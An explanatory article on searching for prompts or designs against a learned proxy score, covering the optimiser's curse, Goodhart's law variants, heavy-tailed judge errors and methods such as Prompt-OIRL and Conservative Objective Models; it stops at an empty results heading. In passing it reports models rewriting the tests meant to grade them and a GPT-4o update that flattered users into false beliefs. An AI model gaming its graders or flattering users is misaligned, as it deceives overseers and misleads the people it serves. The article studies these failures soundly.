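# Searching for model inputs with a learned score: what happens when the true measure of quality is unavailable

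## Background: choosing inputs by an estimated score

A language model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and on its input, the text it receives when used. Changing the weights takes data, hardware and some skill, while changing the input only requires editing text. Much of the work of adapting a model is therefore rewriting its prompt, and researchers have automated a good deal of this. In prompt search, a program proposes versions of a prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the best score, while the model's weights stay fixed. The quality of the chosen prompt therefore depends on how well the score measures quality.

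A company's support team might use a model to answer customers. Before each customer's message, the model reads a system prompt, a standing instruction about how to behave. The team has 100 candidate system prompts and wants the one that produces correct answers most often. Checking an answer properly means looking up the customer's account and the current refund policy, and nobody has time to do that for 100 prompts and thousands of messages. So the team takes 50 old messages, has the model answer them under each prompt, and has a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade the answers.

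Let p be a prompt, or any other input that a search can vary. The true metric J(p) is the quality the searcher cares about, which in this example is the share of all customers' messages that the model would answer correctly under p. The proxy score Ĵ(p) is the estimate that the search maximises, which here is the judge's average grade on the 50 messages, put on the same scale. The gap is Ĵ(p) − J(p), so a positive gap means that the score overestimates the prompt's quality. Signs vary between papers; Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define their "proxy gap" as true minus proxy. The team wants the prompt with the highest J, but the search selects for Ĵ and may return a different one.

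A proxy score can come from a judge or from a learned predictor, also called a surrogate, which is a model trained on past results to estimate the quality of untried inputs. Even a test with a reliable answer key gives only an estimate, since accuracy on 50 questions can differ from accuracy on all the questions users will ask.

Prompt search usually runs for more than one round. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran a typical loop with small open models. In each round, a proposer model read the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The program scored all four on a small set of questions and replaced the current instruction with the best one if it scored higher. The loops ran for up to 20 rounds and, like most such systems, used the same questions in every round.

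Two related methods also maximise an estimate. Best-of-n keeps the prompt fixed, draws n answers to each message and sends the customer the one with the highest score, so it makes a new choice for every message. A prompt search chooses only once, and any mistake in that choice affects every customer. The second method, training, changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward.

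### The optimiser's curse

Even if each prompt's Ĵ is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to J over many samples of messages, the winner's score is still too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest unbiased estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. The top prompt usually got there partly by being good and partly by being lucky with its 50 messages.

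The simplest case has three options whose true values are all zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but slowly. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values of neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of a simulation error, which made the disappointment seem to shrink faster than it does.

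The support team's prompts do differ in quality. Let J vary across the 100 candidates as a standard normal variable, and let the error E = Ĵ − J be another standard normal, independent of J. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of the 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.414, or about 3.55. To find how much of that is quality, the team can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for normal variables. With both averages at zero it reads

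E[J | Ĵ = x] = x · Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(E)).

Here the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. The winner's expected true quality is about 1.77, and the expected gap between its estimated score and its true quality is also about 1.77.

A team that promised its managers a quality of 3.55 should expect to fall short, but its search still did much better than picking a prompt at random, which would have given an expected quality of zero. A team that could see J directly would have reached 2.51. With 1,000 candidates, the expected score rises to 4.58 and the expected quality to 2.29. Gao and colleagues point out that true quality must keep rising with the score as long as overestimation is the only problem. In over-optimisation, by contrast, further search raises the proxy score while the true metric falls, as experiments with reward models have measured.

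These calculations assume one batch of independent candidates. In a loop, each new candidate competes with a prompt that has already won several rounds, so it is usually worse than the current prompt. In some of their runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 questions held out from the search. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise, a rule that adopts anything with a higher score will adopt it 16% of the time, and the measured gain in those cases will average about half a standard deviation. Hu and Tang prove that if every rewrite is equally harmful and each round uses fresh questions, accuracy declines steadily while every adoption looks like an improvement.

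Noise alone can lower true quality if the rule for choosing inputs is careless enough, but how often this happens is less clear. In the one setting where early runs had suggested a loss, eight pre-registered runs ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, with a standard error of 0.7, while the scores the search used rose by 12.5 points. This looks more like no change in true quality than a decline.

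### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. People use the phrase for several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types, according to what breaks the link between the goal and the metric. Several types can occur in the same search.

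Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimiser's curse, because selecting on goal plus noise also selects for noise. The support team's winning prompt happened to get easy messages or generous grades. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to overcome, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. The two statements are compatible. If the team halves the winner's score, as the formula above recommends, they will no longer be surprised by how the prompt performs. But halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the team still deploys the same prompt. The correction can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, for example when the judge has graded one prompt on 10 messages and another on 200.

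Extremal failure occurs when the search leaves the range in which the metric tracked quality. Among the first prompts the team tried, longer answers were usually more complete, so the judge's grades rise with length. A search over thousands of prompts then finds one that produces 1,500 words on how to reset a password. The judge still gives longer answers higher grades, but in this range length no longer goes with quality. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The learned relationship may be a simplification that fits only the middle of the range, as in the password case, or the world may change at some boundary, as it would if the company's chat window cut off answers above a certain length. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an example, and they expect extremal failures to explain most of the decline in their own experiments. Because the change can be abrupt,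 *Embedded Agency* rates extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

As an example of a causal failure, suppose that answers with a link to a help-centre article are correct more often because the model adds a link when it has found the right article. The team notices the pattern and adds "always include a link" to the prompt. Every answer now has a link and the grades go up, but the model finds the right article no more often than before. Links and correctness were correlated in the old answers because both resulted from finding the right article, and the new instruction changes only the links.

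Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. For example, if the company pays a contractor according to the judge's grades, the contractor may write a prompt that adds a note to every answer saying that a supervisor has verified it. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the incentive itself creates the problem, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A blind search could find a prompt that adds the same note by chance. That would be an extremal failure because nobody intended it, but the effect on customers would be the same. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not study adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to carry out such strategies. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues treat it as a current problem and include examples of models that rewrite the tests meant to grade them.

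### Errors with heavy tails

The worked example gave a good result partly because normally distributed errors are almost never enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, which sometimes are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example, while normal distributions have light tails.

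The score can be modeled as quality plus independent error, Ĵ = J + E. Suppose a searcher accepts only inputs that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected quality of the accepted inputs grows without bound. If the error is instead heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter technical sense) and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, expected quality falls back in the limit to the average over all inputs, even though the scores keep rising. Kwa and colleagues call this second outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

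The reason lies in how a prompt comes to score 10. If quality and error are both standard normal, the most likely way is 5 points of quality and 5 of error, so a high score is evidence of both high quality and large error. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 prompts, while a standard normal quality above 10 occurs about once in 10²³. Almost every prompt that scores 10 then has ordinary quality and a very large error.

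A cruder model quantifies the decline. Quality and error are still standard normal, but 1% of prompts, regardless of quality, trigger a fault in the judge that adds 10 points to their scores.

| Prompts tried | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's score, with the fault | Winner's true quality, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.93 | 0.99 |
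| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.89 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 12.13 | 1.06 |

With the fault present, increasing the number of prompts from 10 to 100 more than doubles the expected score but lowers the expected quality. Among 100 prompts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is faulty, and the search selects a faulty prompt however poor it is. Among 1,000 prompts, about ten have the fault, the search chooses among those ten much as it did before, and quality partly recovers. Under a heavy tail, quality does not recover for long, because larger searches keep finding rarer and larger faults.

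El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar result by measuring the correlation between goal and metric among the top-scoring candidates. With normally distributed errors, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, it can turn negative, so that a higher score among the top candidates predicts a worse result. They call this strong Goodhart. They also derive a rough limit on how selective one should be when tails are thick. If goal and metric correlate at 0.99 over all candidates, selecting a fraction smaller than the top 14% may already do harm. Selecting the top 1%, as when picking the best of 100 prompts, would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few judges come near.

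Keeping the system close to where it started does not guarantee safety either. Engineers who train a model against a reward usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed reward a model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence. With the 1/x³ tail, raising the frequency of outputs that score above 1,000 to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average and produces a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of outputs that score above a million to one in 100,000 adds as much to the average, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

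The evidence so far on whether real scorers have such tails is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one of them on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and found rewards that looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token strings with extreme rewards but found no large ones. Yet Gao and colleagues had observed quality decline with their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so whatever increases the error also makes the answer worse.

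Even if a judge's errors average zero at every level of quality, they can mislead a search when their spread depends on quality. For example, a judge might grade very good and very bad prompts perfectly but make erratic, though light-tailed, errors on middling ones. Selecting only the prompts with the highest grades then yields middling prompts, because only they can receive grades far above their true quality, and true quality stops improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the errors again average zero but have their heaviest tails where quality is very low. In that case, stricter selection lowers expected quality without limit. A judge's average error, or its accuracy on typical answers, is therefore a poor guide for the support team to the result of a long search. The result depends on the largest errors and which prompts they affect.

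### Overfitting and over-optimisation

The support team's score can mislead for two reasons that call for different checks. Let J̄(p) be the average grade that the judge would give over all customers' messages instead of the 50 in the sample. Then

Ĵ(p) − J(p) = [Ĵ(p) − J̄(p)] + [J̄(p) − J(p)].

The first bracket is luck with the sample. Overfitting happens when search increases that luck, so the gains fail to carry over to new messages graded in the same way. The second bracket is the judge's own error. To check the winning prompt, the team might draw 50 new messages and have the same judge grade the answers. The new average estimates J̄(p), so any luck in the old one shows up as a drop. The comparison cannot reveal the judge's error, because both averages contain it in full. If the judge overrates a prompt's answers on the first 50 messages, it will overrate them on the next 50 too. Lambert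 makes the same distinction in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, between an overfitted model, which fails to generalise to new examples, and an over-optimised one, which does improve on its metric, but the metric is wrong.

Hu and Tang measured the first bracket almost in isolation, because they used the same fixed scoring rule for search and held-out questions. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 search questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Established tools also overstated their gains. When GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites prompts after reflecting on their failures, selected on 16 questions from a set of bank customers' queries, it showed an improvement of 18.8 points, but the held-out improvement was 1.2. In the loops with 16 search questions, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average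 bias and cut the typical error in the claimed gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Such a test would also detect the downward drift from harmful rewrites.

Fresh data does much less for the second bracket than people expect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the practice of using a predictive model to choose a policy and then estimating the policy's benefit from a model's predictions. Of 55 relevant papers in *Management Science*, 53 did this. The paper also simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data, so that one model chooses the policy and another evaluates it, does not solve the problem in general, because models of the same kind can share the same bias. A support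 team that adds a second judge with the same training and instructions can expect a similar problem.

A well-known training failure shows that an error can pass several checks when the checks share it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, the new version endorsed nearly anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in side-by-side trials had preferred it. The trials involved new conversations and new people, but they measured users' approval, much as the training ratings had. Expert testers had said before the release that the model felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after shipping it.

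## Picking a prompt for each question with a learned predictor of correctness

The support team in the last section chose one prompt for all its customers. A system can also choose a prompt for each question, which is useful because a prompt that helps with one question may hurt on another. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) gives examples from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. In one, a gardener has two plants on each of 40 window ledges, receives 18 more and gives away one from each ledge. Given only the question, the model correctly answered 58. When also told to think step by step, it left out the 18 new plants and answered 40. On a question about a runner's speed, the same instruction turned a wrong answer into a right one.

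To choose well, the system would have to know which prompt leads to the right answer, and at the time of use nobody knows the right answer. Prompt-OIRL, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, substitutes a learned predictor. (The letters stand for offline inverse reinforcement learning, because the method infers a reward from stored records without further calls to the language model.)

### How Prompt-OIRL works

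The first step is to collect records of where prompts worked and where they failed. Researchers who publish a new prompt usually produce such records when they test it on public questions with known answers. Sun and colleagues built a log for six known prompts, ranging from "The answer is:" to an instruction to imagine three experts in discussion. Each row contains a question x, a prompt p and a result r, which is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise.

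In the second step, a classifier learns to predict r from x and p. An embedding model first turns the question and the prompt into lists of 1,536 numbers each, which reflect their meaning. Gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, then turns these numbers into a probability q̂(x, p) that the answer will be correct. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average over all rows of

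−[r log q̂ + (1 − r) log(1 − q̂)].

This loss is small when the classifier gives the actual outcome a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Sun and colleagues also tried neural networks, but these tended to predict the same result for every row.

The third step is best-of-n, applied to prompts instead of answers. For a new question, the system computes q̂ for every candidate prompt and sends only the highest-scoring one to the language model. The proxy score is q̂, and the true metric is whether the answer is correct. By the paper's estimate, choosing among 110 prompts and then answering with GPT-3.5 costs about 0.06 cents per question, compared with about 10 cents for having the model answer under all 110 prompts and criticise its own answers. Extra candidates add almost nothing to the cost, so the search is easy to enlarge, and it matters whether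 q̂ stays reliable when it is used to choose among many prompts.

The experiments covered three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2-7B and TigerBot-13B) and three sets of arithmetic word problems (MAWPS, SVAMP and the harder GSM8K). Sun and colleagues varied K, the number of known prompts in the training log, from one to six. They wrote ten new prompts to test the predictor on unfamiliar ones, though many reworked earlier themes, for example by replacing three experts with three scholars. They also used GPT-4 to generate another 100, mostly analogies such as "Like a bee pollinating flowers, let's gather the essence from each point".

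### What the predictor added

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The "best single prompt" is the one that did best on the training questions.

| Training prompts (K) | Best single prompt for all questions | Predictor chooses among training prompts | Predictor chooses among training and held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
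| 1 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 59.0 |
| 2 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 61.0 |
| 3 | 56.5 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| 5 | 58.9 | 63.0 | 64.1 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 64.6 |

Sun and colleagues report their gains as relative changes. With five training prompts, the full method beats the best single prompt by 8.8%, or 5.2 points. Most of this gain, 4.0 points, comes from choosing among the five training prompts for each question. Adding the held-out prompts as candidates brings another 1.2 points, which the paper reports as 1.8%. With six training prompts, the held-out prompts add only 0.7 points, even though they make the pool of candidates much larger.

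The biggest reported gain, 24.3% with a single training prompt, probably has little to do with prediction. If the log contains only one prompt, the numbers that describe the prompt are the same in every row. A decision tree can split only on values that vary, so a predictor built as the paper describes would give all candidate prompts the same score on any given question. The gain would then depend on how the program breaks ties and on the held-out prompts being better than an average training prompt. The appendix results are consistent with this. Choosing the best of the ten held-out prompts for each model and dataset, and using it for every question, would have given 60.0% on average, slightly more than the method's 59.0%.

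Sun and colleagues also calculated the score of an oracle that picks a prompt leading to the correct answer whenever one exists. It averages 85.1% with the six training prompts and 88.5% when the held-out prompts are included. No predictor could reach these figures, because some prompts lead to the correct answer by chance. Still, the new prompts raised the oracle's score by 3.4 points and the predictor's by only 0.7, so the predictor achieved only a small part of the improvement they made possible.

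### How the predictor does on unfamiliar prompts

A search over new prompts relies on the predictor where it has the least training data. With GPT-3.5 and K = 5, Sun and colleagues found that the predictor was right about 96% of the time on new questions combined with training prompts, on both MAWPS and SVAMP. With held-out prompts, its accuracy fell to 80% on MAWPS and 86% on SVAMP. The predictor was still useful, and much more accurate than GPT-3.5 judging its own answers on MAWPS (66%), though only somewhat more accurate on SVAMP (80%).

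On GSM8K the predictor was much weaker. For GPT-3.5 with held-out prompts, its accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 65.3% for self-criticism. Its precision, the share of correct answers among the cases where it predicted a correct answer, was also 64.8%. Accuracy and precision match when a classifier predicts success every time, because both then equal the overall success rate. The predictor seems to have learned almost nothing about which answers would be correct, though its probabilities may still have ranked some prompts usefully.

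For LLaMA-2 on GSM8K, the predictor's accuracy with held-out prompts was 64.7%, compared with 20.7% for self-criticism. Predicting failure every time would have been right in at least 75.9% of cases, because the best of the ten held-out prompts solved only 24.1% of the questions. The predictor's precision was 24.6%, meaning that about three in four of its predictions of success were wrong.

Kong, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *QPO*, later reran Prompt-OIRL as a baseline for a method of their own. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5 it scored 87.5%, slightly below the 88.0% for a plain step-by-step prompt. On SVAMP it did better than the plain prompt, by 83.7% to 81.0%. The pattern matches the predictor's accuracy on the two datasets, and suggests that a poor predictor mostly wastes the search without doing much damage. A transfer test in the original paper points the same way. A predictor trained on GSM8K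 logs and applied to an easier dataset reached 71.5% with six training prompts, compared with 69.3% for the best single prompt from those logs and 89.4% for a predictor trained on the right kind of question. (The paper labels the easier dataset MAWPS, although the baseline matches its figures for SVAMP.)

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the search will work because the search acts on only the highest prediction for each question. As with the faulty judge in the last section, a predictor that badly overrates 1% of prompts can mislead a search over 110 of them, even if it is right about the other 99%. Another predictor might be right about only 70% of prompts but make all its mistakes on prompts it gives middling scores, which the search would never pick.

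Precision is more relevant than accuracy when choosing the highest-scoring prompt, because it ignores the prompts that the predictor rejects. For TigerBot on MAWPS, the predictor's accuracy on held-out prompts was 49.6%, no better than chance, but its precision was 79.5%. It rejected many prompts that would have worked, but the ones it approved usually did. This makes it better for choosing a prompt than the predictor for LLaMA-2 on GSM8K, despite its lower accuracy. However, precision is an average over every prompt with a predicted probability above one half, while a search over 110 prompts uses only the top-scoring prompt for each question. The paper does not report the precision for those top-scoring prompts.

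An easy way to test this would be to freeze the predictor, increase the number of candidates from one to 110, and record both the predicted and the actual success of the chosen prompt. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this test. The paper varies K from one to six, but this changes the training data along with the candidates. The closest comparison is in the table, between choosing with and without the held-out prompts, which keeps the predictor fixed but covers only two pool sizes.

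With GPT-4 on MAWPS and six training prompts, however, adding the held-out prompts lowered actual success from 97.57% to 97.45%, with similar small declines for four and five training prompts. The predicted success of the chosen prompt cannot have fallen, because adding prompts to the pool never lowers the maximum. This has the form of over-optimisation, but 0.12 points is about two questions out of 1,685, so it could easily be chance.

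### Separating the prompt from the question

A predictor can be accurate just by separating easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose a prompt for a given question. We can write its score for question x and prompt p as a(x) + b(x, p), where a depends only on the question and b also depends on the prompt. When the system compares prompts for one question, a(x) is the same for every prompt and cancels out. A predictor that had learned a perfectly and b not at all could therefore have high accuracy on a mixed set of questions but choose prompts no better than random.

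Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How to Edit*, trained a stronger predictor that shows how much a prediction can depend on the question rather than the prompt. They collected 11,530 prompts for questions on logic, law and science, ran each prompt ten times on LLaMA-3-8B, and counted a prompt as good if more than half of its answers were correct. They then fine-tuned a language model to predict this from the text of the question and the prompt. It was right 83.7% of the time on validation data, compared with 69% for the type of predictor used in Prompt-OIRL. The new predictor also estimates four other quantities. The one with the largest learned weight, 32.7%, is how much the model's answers to the question vary without a prompt, which measures the question's difficulty and is the same for every prompt. The pool contained several prompts per question, and the researchers split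 it by sample. If the same questions appeared in both training and validation, some of the 83.7% may come from the predictor having memorized which questions were hard.

The system built on this predictor rewrites a prompt only if the predicted chance of success is below one half, and in the experiments it had at most three rounds. Because it stops at the first acceptable prompt, it is much less likely to choose one the predictor overrates than a system that takes the highest-scoring of 110. On a legal classification task, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, and on medical questions, a subject absent from the training data, it rose from 47% to 52%. Each task had 100 test questions or fewer, so a five-point gain could be luck, though two other models showed similar gains on the medical questions.

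Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, try to remove the question's contribution to predicted correctness entirely. They worry that people may use elaborate prompts mainly on hard questions. A predictor trained on records of that use would treat elaborate prompts as a cause of failure, and a search guided by it would avoid them for no good reason. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a causal failure.

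The proposed remedy is double machine learning, a technique from economics and statistics. Let Y be the score of an answer, and let x and z be numerical descriptions of the question and the prompt. One model estimates m(x), the average score on questions like x, and a second estimates e(x), the average description of the prompts that people used on such questions. Subtracting these averages leaves Y − m(x), which is how much better or worse the answer was than usual for such a question, and z − e(x), which is how the prompt differed from the usual one. A third model then estimates how the first difference depends on the second. The result is a set of weights θ(x), and the predicted gain from replacing a baseline prompt z₀ with z is

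θ(x) · (z − z₀).

The search writes variants of the baseline prompt, keeps those with the highest predicted gain, and repeats.

This method ranked unseen prompts more accurately than ordinary predictors did. When Chen, Fang and colleagues put an ordinary predictor into the same search, final performance dropped substantially, especially on hard questions. More training data steadily improved the causal version, while results with the ordinary predictors fluctuated or got worse. Since the search procedure stayed the same, this is good evidence that the quality of the predictor limits what a prompt search can achieve.

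It is weaker evidence for the paper's explanation. The researchers created their own logs by running every prompt on every question, for example 201 prompts on each of 185 mathematics problems, so no prompt could look good because it happened to get easier questions. More likely, subtracting difficulty helps because the model then has to predict only the differences between prompts. However, the formula makes the predicted gain proportional to the distance from the baseline prompt, so moving further in a favourable direction always raises the prediction, even far from the tested prompts. A long search could therefore run into the extremal failure that the last section illustrated with the 1,500-word answers.

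### Running the chosen prompts for real

The search never runs the prompts it is choosing between, so none of these predictors' mistakes can be detected during the search. Two other systems use a learned model to shortlist candidates and then test them.

QPO (Kong and colleagues) trains a small language model, GPT-2, to write a new prompt for each question. Each training example has a reward between 0 and 100, based mostly on whether the prompt produced a correct answer and how well it did on average. GPT-2 learns which prompts go with which rewards, and at the time of use the system requests a prompt with a reward of 100. This also maximises a learned estimate, since GPT-2 may write a prompt that only resembles those with high rewards. Between rounds of training, however, the researchers ran the new prompts on the target model and added the results to the training data, so a prompt that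 had looked better than it was went back in with its actual reward.

Over the rounds, the data grew from 283 questions and 150 prompts to an average of 673 questions and 829 prompts, although the number of examples rose by only 17%. On six language tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, QPO averaged 70.9% and Prompt-OIRL 68.5%, even though Prompt-OIRL had the larger dataset. Training for just as long without the new results markedly reduced performance, which Kong and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of correcting mistakes from that of having more varied questions and prompts.

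Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, look for one prompt per task, but they show more clearly how a predictor and real tests can be combined. An evolutionary search first builds a sequence of edits to a hand-written prompt, such as swapping two phrases or paraphrasing a sentence. A second stage then makes small changes to the best sequence, such as swapping a different pair of phrases. It creates ten variants for each adjustable position. The final sequences averaged about 35 edits, so this stage usually produces several hundred prompts, too many to test properly.

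The predictor in this second stage is an ensemble of ten small neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of the prompts and scores that the evolutionary search produced. For every variant, the system computes the average of the ten predictions, which estimates how well the prompt will do, and their variance. A high variance means that the predictions differ widely, usually because the data contain few similar prompts. The system takes the 25 variants with the highest average and the 25 with the highest variance, runs all 50 on real questions and keeps the one with the best measured score.

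Choosing prompts because the predictor is unsure of them is reasonable here because the chosen prompts are then tested, and a bad guess uses up one of 50 test runs. It would be reckless if the prediction were final, and designers who cannot run a test sometimes train the predictor to be pessimistic instead. A prompt that all ten networks overrate will also take up a place in the test, but it will not win unless it does well on the questions. The predictor can still leave good variants out of the 50, and those mistakes go undetected because the variants are never tested.

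Hazman and colleagues tried this on three small models and four tasks, including biomedical questions and hate speech detection. The second stage improved the result in 11 of the 12 model-task combinations and raised the average score on held-out test questions from 54.0 to 57.5. The average gain over the hand-written prompts rose from 44% to 56%. For one model on financial questions, the final prompt still scored lower than the original, at 54.5% against 61.9%.

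It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the predictor. The paper doesn't report the ensemble's accuracy or compare the 50 variants it selected with 50 picked at random. The ensemble's training data were also noisy, because the evolutionary search scored each prompt on only 20 questions. For a prompt with a true accuracy of 70%, such a score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The second stage tested each of the 50 finalists on at least 300 questions, and this more careful measurement might have produced much of the improvement with any reasonable set of variants.

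Accuracy fell for only one combination, Llama 3.2 3B on the biomedical questions, where it went from 70.0% to 66.5%. The predictor may not have caused the drop. The final prompt was the one with the highest of 50 scores measured on 328 questions, so a slightly worse prompt could have replaced a better one because of the optimiser's curse.

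## Designing molecules and other objects with a learned surrogate

Hazman and colleagues could test 50 finalists because running a prompt takes little time. A chemist with 50 promising molecules might need months to make and measure them. In offline model-based optimisation, the searcher takes no new measurements until the search is over. The searcher starts with a fixed set of past designs x and their measured values y, fits a neural network f̂ to these records, and looks for a new design with a higher predicted value. The prediction f̂(x) is the proxy score, and the value f(x) that a measurement would give is the true metric.

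*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes methods that search with a surrogate from methods that train a generative model to produce good designs. Prompt-OIRL is closer to the surrogate methods, but it picks from a list of finished prompts, whereas those methods usually alter the design.

### How gradient ascent finds the network's errors

A design here is a list of numbers, such as the leg lengths and joint positions of a robot. For each number, the network's gradient gives the rate at which the prediction would rise if that number increased slightly. Gradient ascent changes all the numbers at once in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, then recalculates and repeats:

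xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η ∇f̂(xₖ),

where η sets the step size. If e = f̂ − f is the network's error, then ∇f̂ = ∇f + ∇e, so each step climbs the error as well as the true quality. Training keeps the error small at the recorded designs but does not control its slope there. Far from the records, it controls neither.

Suppose a design has 101 numbers. Quality rises at a rate of 1 as the first number increases, and the network has learned this correctly. The other 100 numbers have no effect on quality at first, but the network predicts a small false slope of 0.3 along each of them. These false slopes combine into a slope of √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. Moving one unit along the network's gradient therefore raises the prediction by √(1² + 3²), or 3.16, but raises quality by only 0.32, so nine-tenths of the predicted gain is error.

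Large enough changes to the other 100 numbers will usually affect quality, because a robot with odd enough legs cannot walk. Suppose that moving a distance r along them lowers quality by 0.05r², and that the network has not learned this because no recorded design went that far. Quality then peaks after 3.5 units, at 0.56 above the starting design. After 7 units, quality is back to its starting value, while the prediction has risen by 22.

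Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) observed the same rise and fall in experiments in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Plain gradient ascent did well for a hand-picked number of steps but soon got worse with more. They note that valid designs often fill only a thin region of a high-dimensional space, so an overestimate can easily lead the search outside that region.

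The same calculation produces adversarial examples for image classifiers. An attacker computes how each pixel affects the classifier's output, then changes every pixel slightly so that the classifier mislabels a picture that looks the same to a person. Because the change is too small to alter the correct label, the attacker knows the new prediction is wrong. A designer, however, wants the true value to change and cannot tell a real improvement from a false one. Trabucco and colleagues call the resemblance superficial for another reason. Making the network smoother is a common defence against adversarial examples, but it may not help if true quality itself changes abruptly.

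### Conservative Objective Models

The remedy that Trabucco and colleagues propose, Conservative Objective Models (COMs), trains the network on the points where gradient ascent would end up. Training minimises

½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]).

Here E_D is an average over the recorded designs, and the first term is the usual squared error. E_μ is an average over points generated during training. Each point is the end of 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network, starting from a recorded design. The second term lowers the predictions at these points and raises them at the recorded designs. As the network changes, gradient ascent leads to new points with high predictions, and training lowers those predictions too.

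If training only pushed predictions down, the network could end up underestimating every design, including those with known values. Subtracting the average prediction over recorded designs prevents this, because lowering every prediction by the same amount leaves the bracketed term unchanged. Training instead lowers predictions at the end points relative to those for the recorded designs. Nobody has measured the end points, so training lowers their predictions whether or not they are too high. It penalizes a correctly predicted improvement in the same way as a false one.

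If the weight α is too small, the overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the recorded designs. The program therefore adjusts α during training to keep the bracketed term below a limit τ. Trabucco and colleagues rescale the measured values to a standard deviation of 1 and set τ to 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. With a limit of 0.5, the predicted scores of the end points can average up to half a standard deviation above those of the recorded designs.

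After training, the search starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps, the same number used to create the end points. This sets the length of the search without the true metric and keeps it roughly within the region where training lowered the predictions, which a longer search could leave. Trabucco and colleagues used 50 steps for every task, but the number does not come from the theory. They prove, under assumptions about how smooth the functions are and how the network learns, that with a large enough α the average prediction at the end points will not exceed their average true value. This rules out overestimation on average, but it does not ensure that the designs are good, because the predictions themselves may be low.

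### Results on the benchmark tasks

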